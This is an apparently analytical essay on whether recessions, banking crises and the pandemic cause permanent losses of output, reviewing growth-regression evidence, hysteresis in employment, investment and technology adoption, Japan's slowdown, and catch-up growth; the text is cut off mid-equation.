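Most of the capital and labour that stopped producing in 2020 was still usable. Restaurants, factories and airlines could resume work once governments lifted restrictions and customers returned, as in other rebounds from idle capacity. It also helped that banks in the large economies did not collapse, so viable firms could still borrow, and that governments replaced much of the income that households and firms lost. The IMF credits this spending with supporting the recovery, though the spending also sharply raised public debt.

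The United States and the euro area shared both conditions, so neither can explain much of their later divergence. The conditions may help explain why poorer countries recovered less, since many could not afford comparable support.

Many European countries paid firms to keep workers on furlough, which kept workers attached to their jobs and spared them a spell of unemployment. In the United States, many more people lost their jobs and then found new ones quickly. According to work cited by the IMF, a large share of American productivity growth since 2020 came from people changing jobs. Productivity has typically grown more slowly in countries with furlough schemes, but this is weak evidence against furloughs because many of those countries also suffered most from the energy shock of 2022. Furloughs may have sped up the initial recovery but slowed the later movement of workers out of declining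 industries.

### Why the regions then diverged

The energy shock best explains the euro area's later shortfall. Output was within about half a percent of the path in 2022, but Russia's invasion of Ukraine that February had driven up gas prices, and growth dropped to 0.4 percent in 2023. The IMF attributes much of the lasting losses to the shock. The United States, a net energy exporter, was partly protected.

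The depth of the pandemic recession mattered little by comparison, as Spain and Germany show. Spanish output fell by 10.9 percent in 2020 but was about 10 percent above its 2019 level by 2025. German output fell by only 4.1 percent but was almost exactly at its 2019 level in 2025. Germany depends more on manufacturing, which high energy prices have hurt, while services have driven growth elsewhere in Europe. If damage from the pandemic were the main cause of the shortfall, Spain should have done worse than Germany.

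China's shortfall also has causes that predate the pandemic. Its property market, which had grown on credit, was already showing signs of a downturn in 2020. Consumer confidence plunged in early 2022 and had not recovered three years later. The IMF's *Global Economy Tested Again* (2026) also cites a shrinking labour force and falling returns on investment. A path of 5.7 percent annual growth may have been too optimistic. The pandemic and its restrictions could have worsened the property slump, but national output figures cannot separate the effects of the pandemic from those of the slump.

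The United States had returned to its pre-pandemic path by 2021, so its growth since then is more than a recovery. Part of that growth came from investment, which was about 18 percent higher in 2025 than in 2019, while German investment was about 8 percent lower. Immigration also enlarged the American workforce, which raises total output more than output per person. More recently, spending on artificial intelligence and other technology has added to growth.

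Part of the American lead may not last. In 2024, the IMF judged that the economy was producing more than it could sustain, with unusually strong consumer spending and a large government deficit. The IMF expects the deficit to reach about 7.5 percent of GDP in 2026. The size of the lead also depends on the pre-pandemic forecast. Assuming that the United States would have grown by 2.2 percent a year without the pandemic, instead of 1.7 percent, reduces its lead in 2026 from 4.5 percent to about 1 percent.

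The gaps for 2026 also include the effects of the war in the Middle East and the closure of the Strait of Hormuz, through which about a quarter of the world's seaborne oil used to pass. According to China Daily, the IMF estimates that the closure reduced world growth by about 0.3 percentage points this year, after producers and importers had adapted. The comparison with January 2020 becomes less informative about COVID-19 each year.

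### One recovery among many recessions

COVID-19 is good evidence that output can fall 4 to 7 percent below its path and return within about two years, if the reason for stopping work goes away and workers, machines and know-how survive. It is much weaker evidence about shocks that destroy any of these or prevent them from growing. Even for recessions, the American rebound is only one case in a mixed record, since output returned to its earlier trend after some postwar recessions but not others.

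The pandemic reached all the countries involved at almost the same time, so they are not many independent tests, and there is no unaffected group to compare them with. Governments also responded on a scale that they may not repeat. Later shocks obscured the pandemic's effects. Strong investment and immigration could conceal a lasting loss in the United States, while expensive energy could make a complete recovery in Europe look like a permanent loss.

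## Lasting losses after financial crises and ordinary recessions

Banks in the large economies kept lending during the pandemic, and output soon returned to its earlier trend. After a banking crisis, output has usually stayed below trend for years. Most estimates of the average loss after seven to ten years are between 7 and 10 percent of GDP, or about three years of growth for a typical country. Output also tends to stay below trend after ordinary recessions, but it is harder to show that the recessions are the cause.

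### From a growth regression to a path for output

The best-known estimates come from Cerra and Saxena's 2008 paper, *Growth Dynamics*. Their 2017 paper, *Booms, Crises, and Recoveries*, restates the results for 190 countries. Output stays about 5 percent lower after a balance-of-payments crisis, in which a country runs short of foreign currency, about 10 percent lower after a banking crisis, and about 15 percent lower when both happen at once.

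Their method has two steps. The first is a regression of each country's growth on its own past and on an indicator of crises:

growth(t) = country effect + β₁growth(t−1) + … + β₄growth(t−4) + δ₀D(t) + … + δ₄D(t−4) + error

D is 1 in the year a crisis begins and 0 otherwise. The δ coefficients measure how much growth changes in that year and in each of the next four. The β coefficients measure how much of one year's growth carries over to later years.

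The second step is to put a single crisis into the equation, calculate growth year by year, and add up the results. In an online appendix, Mueller reproduces the regression for banking crises in 125 countries, with every coefficient. In the first year, the crisis lowers growth by 2.24 percentage points. In the second year, the direct effect is 2.78 points, and 29.6 percent of the first year's shortfall carries over, adding 0.66 points. Growth is therefore 3.44 points lower in the second year, and output is 5.7 percent below its old path.

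| Years after the crisis begins | Effect on growth that year | Output relative to its old path |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2.2 points | −2.2% |
| 1 | −3.4 | −5.7% |
| 2 | −1.7 | −7.3% |
| 4 | −0.2 | −8.5% |
| 6 | +0.3 | −7.9% |
| 10 | 0.0 | −7.6% |

The average loss settles at 7.7 percent, somewhat less than the 10 percent that Cerra and Saxena quote. The same calculation gives about 12 percent for upper-middle-income countries, 3 percent for lower-middle-income countries and 8 percent for the poorest.

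*Estimating Hysteresis Effects in Times of Crises* (Cerra, Hakamada and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to data for 1960 to 2019 and finds an average permanent loss of 7.5 percent, almost the same as the earlier estimate. Most of the loss occurs within three years. The estimated loss is 12 percent in advanced economies and 7 percent in emerging ones.

In *How Bad Are Twins?*, Hutchison and Noy found that currency crises in emerging markets between 1975 and 1997 reduced output by 5 to 8 percent over two to four years, and banking crises by 8 to 10 percent. When a country had both, the loss was the sum of the two, with no extra loss from the crises coinciding. This fits Cerra and Saxena's estimate of 15 percent for the combination.

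### Why the method favours permanent losses

Only growth rates appear in the regression. How far output is below its old path has no effect on later growth, so nothing in the equation pulls output back. The long-run loss is

(δ₀ + … + δ₄) ÷ (1 − β₁ − … − β₄)

With Mueller's coefficients, the long-run change in output is −5.98 ÷ 0.78, or −7.7 percent. Output would return to its old path only if the δ coefficients summed to zero, which would require a strong rebound within four years. The method would largely miss a recovery that began in the sixth year, because by then the calculated path depends only on the β coefficients, which describe how growth carries over after all kinds of disturbances, not just banking crises.

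Teulings and Zubanov (2010), in *Is Economic Recovery a Myth?*, show how this calculation can go wrong. Suppose the effect of a banking crisis vanishes after a year, but other shocks to the same economy last much longer. The estimated carry-over mostly reflects the other shocks, so the calculation wrongly spreads the crisis's effect over many years. Small errors in the choice of lags matter too. The numbers in one of their examples imply that dropping a minor lag because it looks insignificant makes 26 percent of a shock seem to remain after ten years, when the true share is 16 percent. But in their simulations, leaving out the later effects of a crisis made the long-run output loss look too small.

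They instead estimated the loss directly, with a separate regression for each number of years after a crisis, as Jordà and colleagues did for pandemics. The regressions use the level of output and include a time trend, so they can detect a return to trend.

Direct estimates have their own bias, which makes the loss from a crisis look too small. Suppose a country's only banking crisis begins in year 5. The regression for four years ahead relates conditions in year 2 to output in year 6. It treats year 2 as free of crisis, but the crisis has already lowered output by year 6. This makes the estimate of the country's normal output too low, and the loss is measured against that estimate. Teulings and Zubanov correct for this by adding to each regression the crises that begin in the intervening years.

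The next table compares Mueller's coefficients with direct estimates from the first version of Teulings and Zubanov's paper, which uses 89 banking crises in 99 countries between 1974 and 2001.

| Years after the crisis begins | Loss from the growth regression | Direct estimate, uncorrected | Direct estimate, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.7% | 3.2% | 3.2% |
| 4 | 8.5% | 6.4% | 8.4% |
| 7 | 7.7% | 6.9% | 12.2% |
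| 10 | 7.6% | 0.7% | 8.5% |

With the correction, the average country's estimated loss after ten years is as large as it was after four, whereas the uncorrected estimates show an almost complete recovery. The corrected estimates are probably more reliable. When Teulings and Zubanov tested the methods on 1,000 artificial datasets with known losses, the corrected estimates came closest to the true values.

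In the revised paper, the estimated loss after ten years is about 9 percent, with 10 to 12 percent in Africa and 6 to 7 percent elsewhere. However, the ten-year estimates use only about 15 years of data per country, and one version of the calculation is consistent with a complete recovery. The evidence is strong for a loss lasting seven or eight years but much weaker for a permanent one.

A simpler method gives a similar figure. An IMF study of 88 banking crises, summarised in *Financial Crises Tend to Have Long Impact on the Economy*, compared output per person with its trend before each crisis. Seven years after a crisis, output per person was on average about 10 percent below that trend.

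### The time it takes to regain the old peak

Reinhart and Rogoff (2014), in *Recovery from Financial Crises*, measured how long countries took to regain their previous peak in GDP per person. They studied 100 systemic banking crises, 63 of them in advanced economies, most of which occurred before the Second World War or after 2007.

| | All 100 crises | Advanced economies | Emerging markets |
|---|---|---|---|
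| Average fall from peak to low point | 11.3% | 9.6% | 14.2% |
| Average time to regain the peak | 8.4 years | 7.4 years | 9.9 years |
| Median time to regain the peak | 6.5 years | 6 years | 8 years |
| Share with a second downturn before regaining the peak | 43% | 43% | 43% |

These times understate how long a return to trend would take, as Reinhart and Rogoff acknowledge. If income per person would otherwise have grown by 2 percent a year, a country that regains its peak after six and a half years is still 12 percent below the level it would have reached.

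These figures also include delays that the banks did not cause. Many of the crises came with a currency collapse, a government default or a fall in the price of the country's main exports. Spain took 26 years to regain its 1931 peak, but it also fought a civil war during that time. The figures therefore describe what tends to happen to countries whose banks fail, not the damage from the failures alone.

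These slow recoveries are compatible with Bordo and Haubrich's evidence that American output often rebounded strongly after financial crises. Output can grow fast from a low point and still remain below its old peak for years, as it did in the 1930s.

### Differences between crises

Laurence Ball's *Long-Term Damage from the Great Recession in OECD Countries* (2014) found that 23 countries lost an average of 8.4 percent of potential output after the 2008 crisis, weighted by the size of each economy. Australia and Switzerland lost almost nothing, while Greece, Hungary and Ireland lost more than 30 percent. In the worst-hit countries, potential output was also growing more slowly than before, so the gap was still widening.

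Ball also found that potential output fell short of its old trend by nearly as much as actual output did. This finding is less informative than it seems because he used official estimates of potential output, which Coibion and colleagues showed tend to follow actual output down. The differences between countries are more reliable than the average, since the economies of Greece and Australia clearly performed very differently over the decade.

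Christina Romer and David Romer (2017), in *New Evidence on the Aftermath of Financial Crises in Advanced Countries*, doubt that there is a typical outcome. Most lists of crises were compiled in hindsight, so an economist may be more likely to include a banking problem if a deep recession followed. To avoid this bias, Romer and Romer scored financial distress in 24 countries from 1967 to 2012, on a scale from 0 to 15, using reports that the OECD published twice a year during that period. On average, the fall in output after a crisis was persistent but moderate, and its size depended on which countries and years they included. Outcomes differed greatly from one crisis to the next, partly because financial distress was more severe or lasted longer in some countries.

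In a companion paper, *Why Some Times Are Different*, they found that the authorities' room to cut interest rates and borrow explained much of the rest. Output fell by less than 1 percent where interest rates were above zero and public debt was low before the crisis, and by almost 10 percent where neither condition held. Countries with low debt may also be better run in other ways, so this comparison probably exaggerates what stimulus can do. Still, it suggests that the policy response to a crisis can reduce the loss. Cerra and Saxena likewise report that monetary and fiscal stimulus, a cheaper currency and foreign aid have each helped countries recover part of their losses.

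A few countries recover fully, as Mexico did after 1994 and Turkey after its crisis in 2000. Cecchetti, Kohler and Upper (2009) found that even where trend growth was higher after a banking crisis than before it, countries took years to make up the lost output.

### Recessions without a banking crisis

After 2008, output often fell below its earlier trend even in countries that had no banking crisis. Cerra, Hakamada and colleagues extended each country's trend from 2000 to 2008 and compared it with output in 2015 to 2017. Output was below trend in 90 percent of the 24 countries that had had a banking crisis and 65 percent of the 168 that had not. Chen, Mrkaic and Nabar (2019), in *The Global Economic Recovery 10 Years After the 2008 Financial Crisis*, also found persistent losses in both groups.

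The 65 percent figure probably overstates the damage, because the world economy grew unusually fast in the years used to estimate the trend. The difference between the two groups is better evidence, and it suggests that bank failures add to the loss.

Cerra and Saxena looked for lasting losses in a much larger set of recessions, covering 584 low points in 160 countries between 1974 and 2012. If economies normally returned to trend, growth should be unusually fast in the first years of a recovery, so they compared growth in those years with each country's average growth in all years of expansion.

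| Type of recession | First year of recovery | First four years of recovery |
|---|---|---|
| With a banking crisis | 0.8 points slower | 0.6 points slower |
| Without a banking crisis | 0.5 points slower | 0.3 points slower |

This is good evidence against a rapid return to trend in the typical country, but it does not rule out a partial recovery. Average growth in expansion years is higher than average growth overall because it excludes years when output fell. A country could therefore grow a little more slowly than in a normal expansion and still move closer to a trend line based on all years. Partial recovery would also fit the estimate by Kohlscheen and colleagues that about half of the fall in output persisted in 12 advanced economies.

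The result also seems to conflict with unemployment's strong tendency to fall after it has risen, which Cerra and Saxena call a puzzle. Okun's law holds well as an economy enters a recession, but in the recovery unemployment falls without the faster growth that the law predicts. The American recovery after 2009 followed this pattern.

Blanchard and colleagues studied 122 recessions and found that output stayed below the adjusted trend in 69 percent of cases, averaged over their different trend lines. In about a third of all cases, the gap was also widening. Even if recessions had no lasting effect, output would end up below trend by chance in nearly half of cases, so the 69 percent should be compared with that baseline.

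Blanchard and colleagues also compared the later gap with the fall in output during the recession, for the 68 recessions in which output fell by more than 2 percent. The gap was typically one to two times as large as the fall. They had expected a ratio between 0 and 1 if the gap were only the part of the fall that was never recovered, so they take the higher ratio as a sign that something else also contributed.

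Part of the excess is arithmetic, however, because the fall is measured from the peak, while the gap is measured from a trend that keeps rising. If output falls by 3 percent over a year in which it would normally have grown by 2 percent, it ends up about 5 percent below its path. If output recovers none of that ground, the ratio of the gap to the fall is already about 1.6.

### Whether slower growth came first

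These studies show that output is low after crises and recessions, but not that the crises and recessions caused it. Output may have been unsustainably high beforehand, in which case the apparent loss is only a return to normal. Cerra and Saxena tested this by comparing growth in the three years up to each peak with average growth in expansion years. Growth was about 0.4 percentage points below that average before recessions and 0.4 to 0.8 points below it before banking crises. Output was therefore not generally booming beforehand, although credit and house prices often rise quickly before a crisis.

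Teulings and Zubanov's test is less conclusive. They estimate that output was 2.6 percent above normal in the year before a banking crisis, but the standard error is 3.3 percentage points, so the estimate is consistent with either no boom or a large one.

Slow growth before a crisis is evidence against the boom explanation, but it would be expected if worsening growth prospects caused the crisis. When a country's growth prospects worsen, firms invest less, households spend less, and some borrowers can no longer repay their loans. This may lead to a recession or a banking crisis, after which output stays below its old trend because growth had already slowed.

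Cerra and Saxena reply that forecasters were too optimistic before crises and were slow to lower their forecasts. If people did not expect slower growth, the expectation cannot have caused the crisis. But a slowdown can do harm before anyone recognises it, because loans go bad when incomes are lower than expected. Blanchard and colleagues make a similar point about recessions and cite evidence that productivity often weakens late in an expansion. According to Cerra, Hakamada and colleagues, Cerra and Saxena concede in their 2008 paper that they cannot rule out reverse causation.

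One event may also have caused both the recession and the later weakness. A lasting rise in the price of oil, for example, can start a recession and make an economy less productive for years. Blanchard and colleagues therefore sorted the recessions they studied by probable cause. The percentages are averages over their different trend lines.

| Type of recession | Number | Output still below trend | Gap also widening |
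|---|---|---|---|
| With a rise in oil prices | 18 | 90% | 76% |
| With a financial crisis | 23 | 83% | 35% |
| With rising inflation | 77 | 72% | 34% |
| With falling inflation | 45 | 63% | 29% |
| Caused by deliberate disinflation | 28 | 63% | 20% |

The categories of recession overlap. Output stayed low most often after oil shocks, which is what we would expect if the shocks themselves did lasting harm. But most of these recessions occurred in the 1970s, when growth was slowing in many rich countries, and that slowdown may also explain why output so often fell further below its earlier trend.

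Recessions caused by deliberate disinflation are the most useful for testing whether recessions cause lasting losses or only coincide with them. In these recessions, mostly in the 1980s, central banks raised interest rates sharply to bring down inflation, not because they expected productivity to slow, and high interest rates do not directly destroy an economy's capacity. Yet output was below trend afterward in 63 percent of cases, which Blanchard and colleagues take as a sign that recessions do lasting damage.

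The sample is small for such an important conclusion. If output were equally likely to end up above or below trend after a recession, there would still be about a 9 percent chance of it ending up below trend after 18 or more of 28 recessions. The real uncertainty is greater, because many of these recessions happened at about the same time in the same world economy.

Evidence on prices also supports the view that weak demand can do lasting damage. Cerra and Saxena found that in advanced countries, prices end up about 4 percent lower after a banking crisis than they would otherwise have been. If the only problem were lost capacity, goods would be scarcer and prices should rise.

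The second finding comes from a statistical model by Furlanetto and colleagues (2023). Earlier models of this type assumed that demand shocks have no permanent effect on output. Furlanetto and colleagues dropped that assumption and, according to Cerra, Hakamada and colleagues, attributed about half of long-run output growth to demand shocks with permanent effects.

Slower underlying growth probably explains part of the loss after many recessions, especially those of the 1970s and the American one that began in 2007. It is less convincing as an explanation for all of the loss after banking crises, because these have occurred in countries at very different times and stages of development. An average loss of 7 to 10 percent is therefore best treated as an upper estimate of the output lost because of the banking crisis itself.

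## How lost research, investment and skills lower the path

A temporary shock can lower output permanently only if it leaves the economy with fewer people in work, less capital or worse technology than it would otherwise have had. Economists call such lasting effects hysteresis. The evidence for hysteresis after recessions is strongest for employment. For technology, whether the loss is permanent depends largely on whether firms only postponed using new ideas or nobody produced the ideas at all.

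### Workers who do not come back

British unemployment never exceeded 3.3 percent between 1945 and 1970, but by 1985 it was 12 percent, and forecasters expected little improvement in Britain or elsewhere in Western Europe. Inflation should fall fast when unemployment is far above its normal rate, but it rose slightly in Britain and West Germany between 1984 and 1985. The normal rate of unemployment seemed to have followed the actual rate upward.

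In *Hysteresis and the European Unemployment Problem*, Blanchard and Summers (1986) considered two ways a temporary downturn could do lasting damage through the labour market. One is that people without jobs lose skills, stop looking for work or retire early. A boom can have the opposite effect. American women who had been old enough to work during the Second World War were more likely to be in the labour force in 1950 than prewar trends implied, while younger women were less likely to be. Blanchard and Summers thought this channel was real but probably too weak to explain everything. They questioned why so many people would retire early because of a temporary downturn if the decision were irreversible.

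In *Hysteresis in Unemployment* (1986), Blanchard and Summers preferred an explanation based on who sets wages. Suppose employers bargain only with their present employees, who want the highest wage that still keeps them in work. After a shock destroys jobs, the people who lost them have no say, and the smaller group that remains sets a wage that protects only its own jobs. Employment then stays at its new level until another shock moves it. Blanchard and Summers also discuss the idea that the long-term unemployed hold wages down much less than people who have just lost their jobs.

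Recent American evidence fits lost skills and discouragement better than wage bargaining. In *Estimating Hysteresis Effects* (2023), Furlanetto, Lepetit and colleagues used quarterly data for 1983 to 2019 on output, prices, employment and investment. They classified a shock as demand if output and prices first moved in the same direction, and as supply if the two moved in opposite directions. They allowed one shock of each kind to have permanent effects, and estimated that permanent demand shocks account for more than half of the variation in output.

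Nearly all of the lasting loss came from lower employment, while output per worker hardly changed. After such a shock, unemployment began to fall within two or three years. But a larger share of the unemployed had been out of work for more than six months, fewer adults were in the labour force, and more people applied for disability benefits, which recipients rarely stop claiming. This helps explain why output can stay below its old path even after unemployment recovers.

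The result depends heavily on the period studied. When the data start in 1949, permanent demand shocks explain much less of the variation in output, and adding only the years 1978 to 1982 overturns the main finding. Output and inflation swung so widely in those years that the years dominate the estimates. Furlanetto and colleagues argue that it is better to study a period in which the economy behaved consistently. Their argument is reasonable, but the period they prefer contains only three recessions.

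### Investment that firms never made up

Firms also invest less in a recession. If investment is a fifth below normal for three years, capital ends up about 4.5 percent smaller and output about 1.5 percent lower. As before, half the gap closes in about 13 years. These estimates use the earlier figures for the Solow model and assume a capital stock worth three years of output.

Lost investment explains a long shortfall in output better than a permanent one. Blanchard and Summers also doubted that it explained much of European unemployment. Rearmament quickly restored employment in several countries after the low investment of the 1930s, and many countries reached full employment after the Second World War with much less civilian capital than they had before it.

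Furlanetto and colleagues found that investment stays lower after a permanent demand shock. But an economy with fewer people in work needs fewer machines, so the lower investment may result from the fall in employment rather than being a separate cause of lower output.

### Invention and adoption

A new technology raises productivity only once firms use it. Anzoategui, Comin and colleagues (2019), in *Endogenous Technology Adoption and R&D as Sources of Business Cycle Persistence*, therefore model invention and adoption as separate stages. Z is the number of technologies that exist, and A is the number in use:

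Z(t+1) = φ × Z(t) + new inventions

A(t+1) = φ × [A(t) + λ × (Z(t) − A(t))]

Each period is a quarter, in which 2 percent of technologies become obsolete and the remaining share, φ, is 98 percent. The chance that an unused technology is adopted in a given quarter, λ, is normally 5 percent, so the average wait is five years. TFP depends on A, which counts only adopted technologies, so an invention does not raise TFP until it is adopted.

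Inventing technologies and putting them to use both require skilled workers. In the model, a recession begins when households and investors want to hold safe assets instead of spending or taking risks. Firms expect lower profits, so new technology is worth less to them, but skilled workers' wages are slow to fall. Firms therefore hire fewer people for both stages. After 2008, the Federal Reserve could not cut interest rates below zero to offset this, which made the downturn deeper.

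Research and development (R&D) spending falls in recessions. Of 29 American industries with substantial R&D, 19 cut it around the 2001 recession. The economist Joseph Schumpeter had expected firms to do more research in recessions, because moving people into research gives up less production when sales are weak.

Adoption is harder to measure. Anzoategui and colleagues used surveys of how many firms had taken up each of 26 technologies between 1947 and 2003, 21 of them in Britain and five in the United States. They ranged from tunnel kilns and tufted carpets to CT scanners. For each technology, they calculated the ratio of firms that used it to firms that did not, and related the growth of this ratio to the business cycle:

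growth of the ratio = technology effect + effect of the technology's age + β × (GDP per person relative to trend) + error

The estimate of β is about 3.7, meaning that the ratio grew about 3.7 percentage points more slowly when GDP per person was 1 percent below trend. This is good evidence that adoption slows in bad times, though the sample is mostly British industrial equipment and ends before the financial crisis. In 2009, during the crisis, three internet technologies spread among British firms about three-quarters more slowly than average.

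Anzoategui and colleagues then estimated the whole model on American data. Between 2005 and 2015, TFP fell by about 8 percentage points relative to its trend. They attribute about 6 of these points to changes in invention and adoption. From the end of 2007 onward, the collapse in demand caused nearly all of the fall in this component, mainly by slowing firms' adoption of technology. Reduced capital explains little of the fall in output per hour, which was only about half a point larger than the fall in TFP.

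They do not expect every recession to have this effect. They think strong monetary and fiscal support brought a quick rebound after the 1981–82 recession and that productivity did not suffer noticeably.

### Delayed adoption and missing research

Slowdowns in the two stages have very different consequences once the recession ends. The table applies the two equations, with the model's normal values, to two three-year slowdowns. In one, the adoption rate halves, and in the other, the number of new inventions relative to existing ones halves.

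| TFP relative to its old path | After the three years | 5 years later | 10 years later | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption rate halves | −5.0% | −0.9% | −0.2% | 0 |
| New inventions halve | −2.1% | −5.3% | −6.0% | −6.2% |

Slower adoption reduces productivity growth immediately, but the unused technologies are still available. When the adoption rate returns to normal, firms have more of them to choose from, so productivity grows faster than usual until it has caught up. Less research means fewer inventions, but this has little effect at first because firms are still adopting older ones. The loss then grows for years after research has returned to normal.

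The loss from missing research is permanent here, as in Romer's model, but in Jones's it would shrink if research capacity had kept growing.

An ordinary recession would also reduce the number of inventions by far less than half. By the model's estimates, a 10 percent cut in research reduces new inventions by only about 4 percent, because the remaining researchers duplicate each other's work less. Three years of such a cut would eventually lower TFP by about 0.5 percent. If the model is right, most of the productivity lost after 2008 was therefore recoverable. Anzoategui and colleagues estimate that after the recession the stock of unused technologies reached its highest level in the period they studied, and they expected productivity growth to pick up if a stronger economy raised the adoption rate.

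### The lasting effect on productivity

Massari and Shadmani estimate a larger permanent loss with a method that requires fewer assumptions about how firms behave. They used quarterly American data from 1949 to 2019 on R&D spending, TFP and cyclical unemployment, the difference between actual unemployment and CBO's estimate of its normal rate. They predicted each variable from the previous five quarters of all three, then traced what happened after an unexpected rise in unemployment.

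R&D growth fell first, and TFP growth followed about a year later. When cyclical unemployment peaked 1 percentage point above its average, TFP ended up about 1.3 percent lower. TFP growth was only slightly below normal in any one year, but unemployment took about four years to recover, so the losses accumulated.

| Period | Estimated effect of the business cycle on TFP |
|---|---|
| Boom of the late 1960s | +7.5% |
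| Disinflation of the early 1980s | −5% |
| 2008 to 2015 | −6% |

The timing fits the idea that research drives productivity but does not show that the loss is permanent. The calculation uses only the growth rate of TFP, a weakness it shares with the growth regressions for banking crises. Massari and Shadmani also do not separate invention from adoption, so a slow recovery in adoption could look like a permanent loss.

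Massari and Shadmani's estimate for the early 1980s conflicts with the view of Anzoategui and colleagues that the 1981–82 recession did not noticeably harm productivity. One possible reason is that Massari and Shadmani assume every rise in unemployment has a proportional effect, regardless of its cause or the policy response.

Furlanetto and colleagues, however, found that output per worker hardly changed after a permanent demand shock. R&D fell and total factor productivity eventually declined, but other changes offset this. For example, less productive workers were more likely to lose their jobs, which raised the average productivity of those who remained. The studies therefore mostly agree that recessions reduce research, but not on how much this lowers output per worker.

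### The slowdown that began before 2008

The main objection to blaming the recession for the American slowdown is that TFP growth fell three years before the recession began, in the last quarter of 2004 by Fernald's dating. He finds that growth was high until early 1973, low until 1995 and high again from 1996 until the 2004 slowdown.

Massari and Shadmani accept that the slowdown began in 2004 for reasons unrelated to the business cycle. They estimate that the cycle accounts for about half of the difference in growth between the fast and slow periods since 1948, or about 0.6 percentage points a year. These periods would still be visible without recessions and booms.

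Anzoategui and colleagues also find that TFP was falling relative to trend before the recession. They attribute the decline from 2005 to 2007 mainly to less productive research, and patent applications per researcher did fall after 2001. The 6 points they attribute to invention and adoption therefore include a decline that the 2008 crisis cannot have caused. Massari and Shadmani describe their own figure of 6 percent as remarkably similar, but it covers only the years from 2008 and only the effect of the business cycle.

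The model would also tend to attribute a long slowdown to invention or adoption even if it had another cause, because it assumes that all other changes in TFP fade. At the estimated rate, half of such a change disappears in about three and a half years. The evidence that adoption slowed in the recession is convincing, but the estimate of how much this reduced productivity is much less certain.

### Whether recessions clear out weak firms

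Recessions might also raise productivity by driving out the least efficient firms and freeing their workers and customers for better ones. Schumpeter held this view during the Great Depression, and economists formalised it in the early 1990s. If this cleansing effect were strong enough, output could end up above its old path.

In *Not-So-Cleansing Recessions*, Bajo, Bennhoff and Ferrari (2026) found some support in Spanish company records for the idea that recessions replace less productive firms with more productive ones. From 2002 to 2006, firms that opened were about as productive as firms that closed. From 2007 to 2009, the new firms were clearly more productive. But the number of firms fell well below its earlier trend and stayed there.

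Fewer firms means fewer products, and this can cost more than the improvement in the average firm is worth. A manufacturer that can choose among many specialised components, for instance, can produce more than one that has to make do with a few. In the simplest version of the model, the long-run effect of a recession depends on two numbers. The first, q, measures how much output rises with the number of products. The second, σ, measures how easily buyers can substitute one product for another. A recession raises output in the long run only if

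q < 1 ÷ (σ − 1)

Bajo and colleagues estimated σ and q from data on 56 industries in 43 countries. The median σ is 5.8, which puts the right-hand side at about 0.21, while their estimates of q are between 0.51 and 0.63. At these values, losing 10 percent of products would reduce output by roughly 5 to 6 percent, and better firms would add back only about 2 percent. They conclude that the loss of variety outweighs the cleansing effect in 54 of the 56 industries.

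The estimate of q is the weakest part of this argument. It is based on how much an industry's output rises when foreign demand for it increases, and it attributes all of the extra gain to greater variety, though some may come from other advantages of size. But two studies that used different methods put q at 0.3 and 0.49, both still above the threshold for the median industry.

In a simulation of the Spanish recession, in which a fifth of firms close, the number of products is still 9 percent lower after 15 years. Temporary subsidies that keep firms open prevent most of the damage. This result applies to firms that would be viable in normal times, and the subsidies would help less if many of the firms would have failed anyway.

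### Slower growth in Japan after 1990

In all these accounts, growth eventually returns to its normal rate. If a temporary shock keeps growth lower, economists call the effect super-hysteresis, and Japan is the standard example. Its TFP grew by 1.7 percent a year from 1970 to 1992, but only 0.7 percent a year from 1993 to 2019, after share and property prices had collapsed. By 2019, TFP was about 23 percent below the level it would have reached at the earlier growth rate.

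León-Ledesma and Shibayama (2023), in *(Endogenous) Growth Slowdowns*, show how a temporary crisis could have this effect. In their model, basic researchers add to a stock of knowledge, and developers search that stock for ideas they can turn into products. A larger stock makes both groups more successful, which attracts more people into research and enlarges the stock further. The process can also run in reverse, so that less knowledge leads to fewer products, lower rewards and less research.

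The economy therefore has two stable growth rates, one high and one low, with a threshold between them. After a mild shock, it returns to high growth. A deep or long enough shock reduces the stock of knowledge so much that the economy crosses the threshold and continues toward low growth even after the shock ends.

| | TFP growth a year |
|---|---|
| Model, high-growth path | 1.7% |
| Japan, 1970–92 | 1.7% |
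| Model, average over 30 years after the combined shock | 0.75% |
| Japan, 1993–2019 | 0.7% |
| Model, low-growth path | 0.2% |

The shock combines a financial crisis, which makes investment more expensive, with an end to population growth and a rise in the share of people who do not work. The demographic change alone would have slowed growth only slightly, and a financial crisis alone would have had to be extremely deep or long to have the same effect as the combined shock. A milder crisis was enough when the two occurred together, which León-Ledesma and Shibayama call a "wretched coincidence".

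One of the model's parameters was chosen to match the years before 1992, so that match is not evidence for the model. The match with later years is more informative, and Japanese patent applications and scientific publications did decline relative to American ones. However, the estimates of how researchers and knowledge combine come from only about two decades of data, all from after the crisis.

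Japanese growth had also been slowing for other reasons. In Gilchrist and Williams's figures, TFP growth had already more than halved by the 1980s, as Japan caught up with American technology. The crisis may have worsened a slowdown that would have happened anyway, much as in the United States after 2004.

If the model is right, the end of a crisis does not restore growth, but a large, long-lasting subsidy for basic research could return the economy to the high-growth path. The subsidy would cost less if it began before the stock of knowledge had fallen far. A general increase in government spending would not work, because it would draw workers away from research.

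## Catching up with a known frontier and losing time at the frontier

A country behind the technology frontier, the best methods in use anywhere, can grow quickly by adopting what others have already developed, while a country at the frontier has to develop new methods itself. Japan had few foreign methods left to copy by 1990, which is one reason its growth slowed. After losing five years, a follower can copy what the leader did in the meantime, but a leader may have nobody to copy.

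### Why followers can grow fast

The economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron argued, in essays collected in 1962, that backwardness can be an advantage. Countries that industrialised after Britain could start with modern machinery and large factories instead of repeating Britain's experiments, so their industry often grew in a sudden spurt. But they lacked things that Britain had built slowly, such as a class of rich private investors, and had to find substitutes. Large banks financed industry in Germany, and the state did so in Russia.

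*Catching Up, Forging Ahead, and Falling Behind* (Abramovitz, 1986) sets out the conditions for this advantage more explicitly. When a leading country replaces an old machine, it gains only the improvements made since it bought that machine. A follower can jump from an outdated method to the best one available, so the further behind it is, the faster its productivity can grow. But it can do this only if it has enough "social capability", which includes education, technical and managerial experience, and a working financial system. Countries with old technology but good schools and institutions therefore have the most potential for fast growth.

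Abramovitz admitted that nobody knew how to measure much of social capability. This makes the argument hard to test, because when a poor country fails to catch up, one can always say afterwards that it lacked the capability.

Abramovitz found, in more than a century of data on countries that are now industrialised, that those with lower productivity tended to grow faster. But the countries converged strongly only in the 25 years after the Second World War, when those behind could draw on a large backlog of technology they had not yet adopted. Some of that growth was recovery from the war, and Eichengreen and Ritschl consider this recovery more important for West Germany than catching up with a leader.

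### The Nelson-Phelps equation

Richard Nelson and Edmund Phelps turned this idea into an equation in 1966:

growth rate of A = Φ × (T − A) ÷ A

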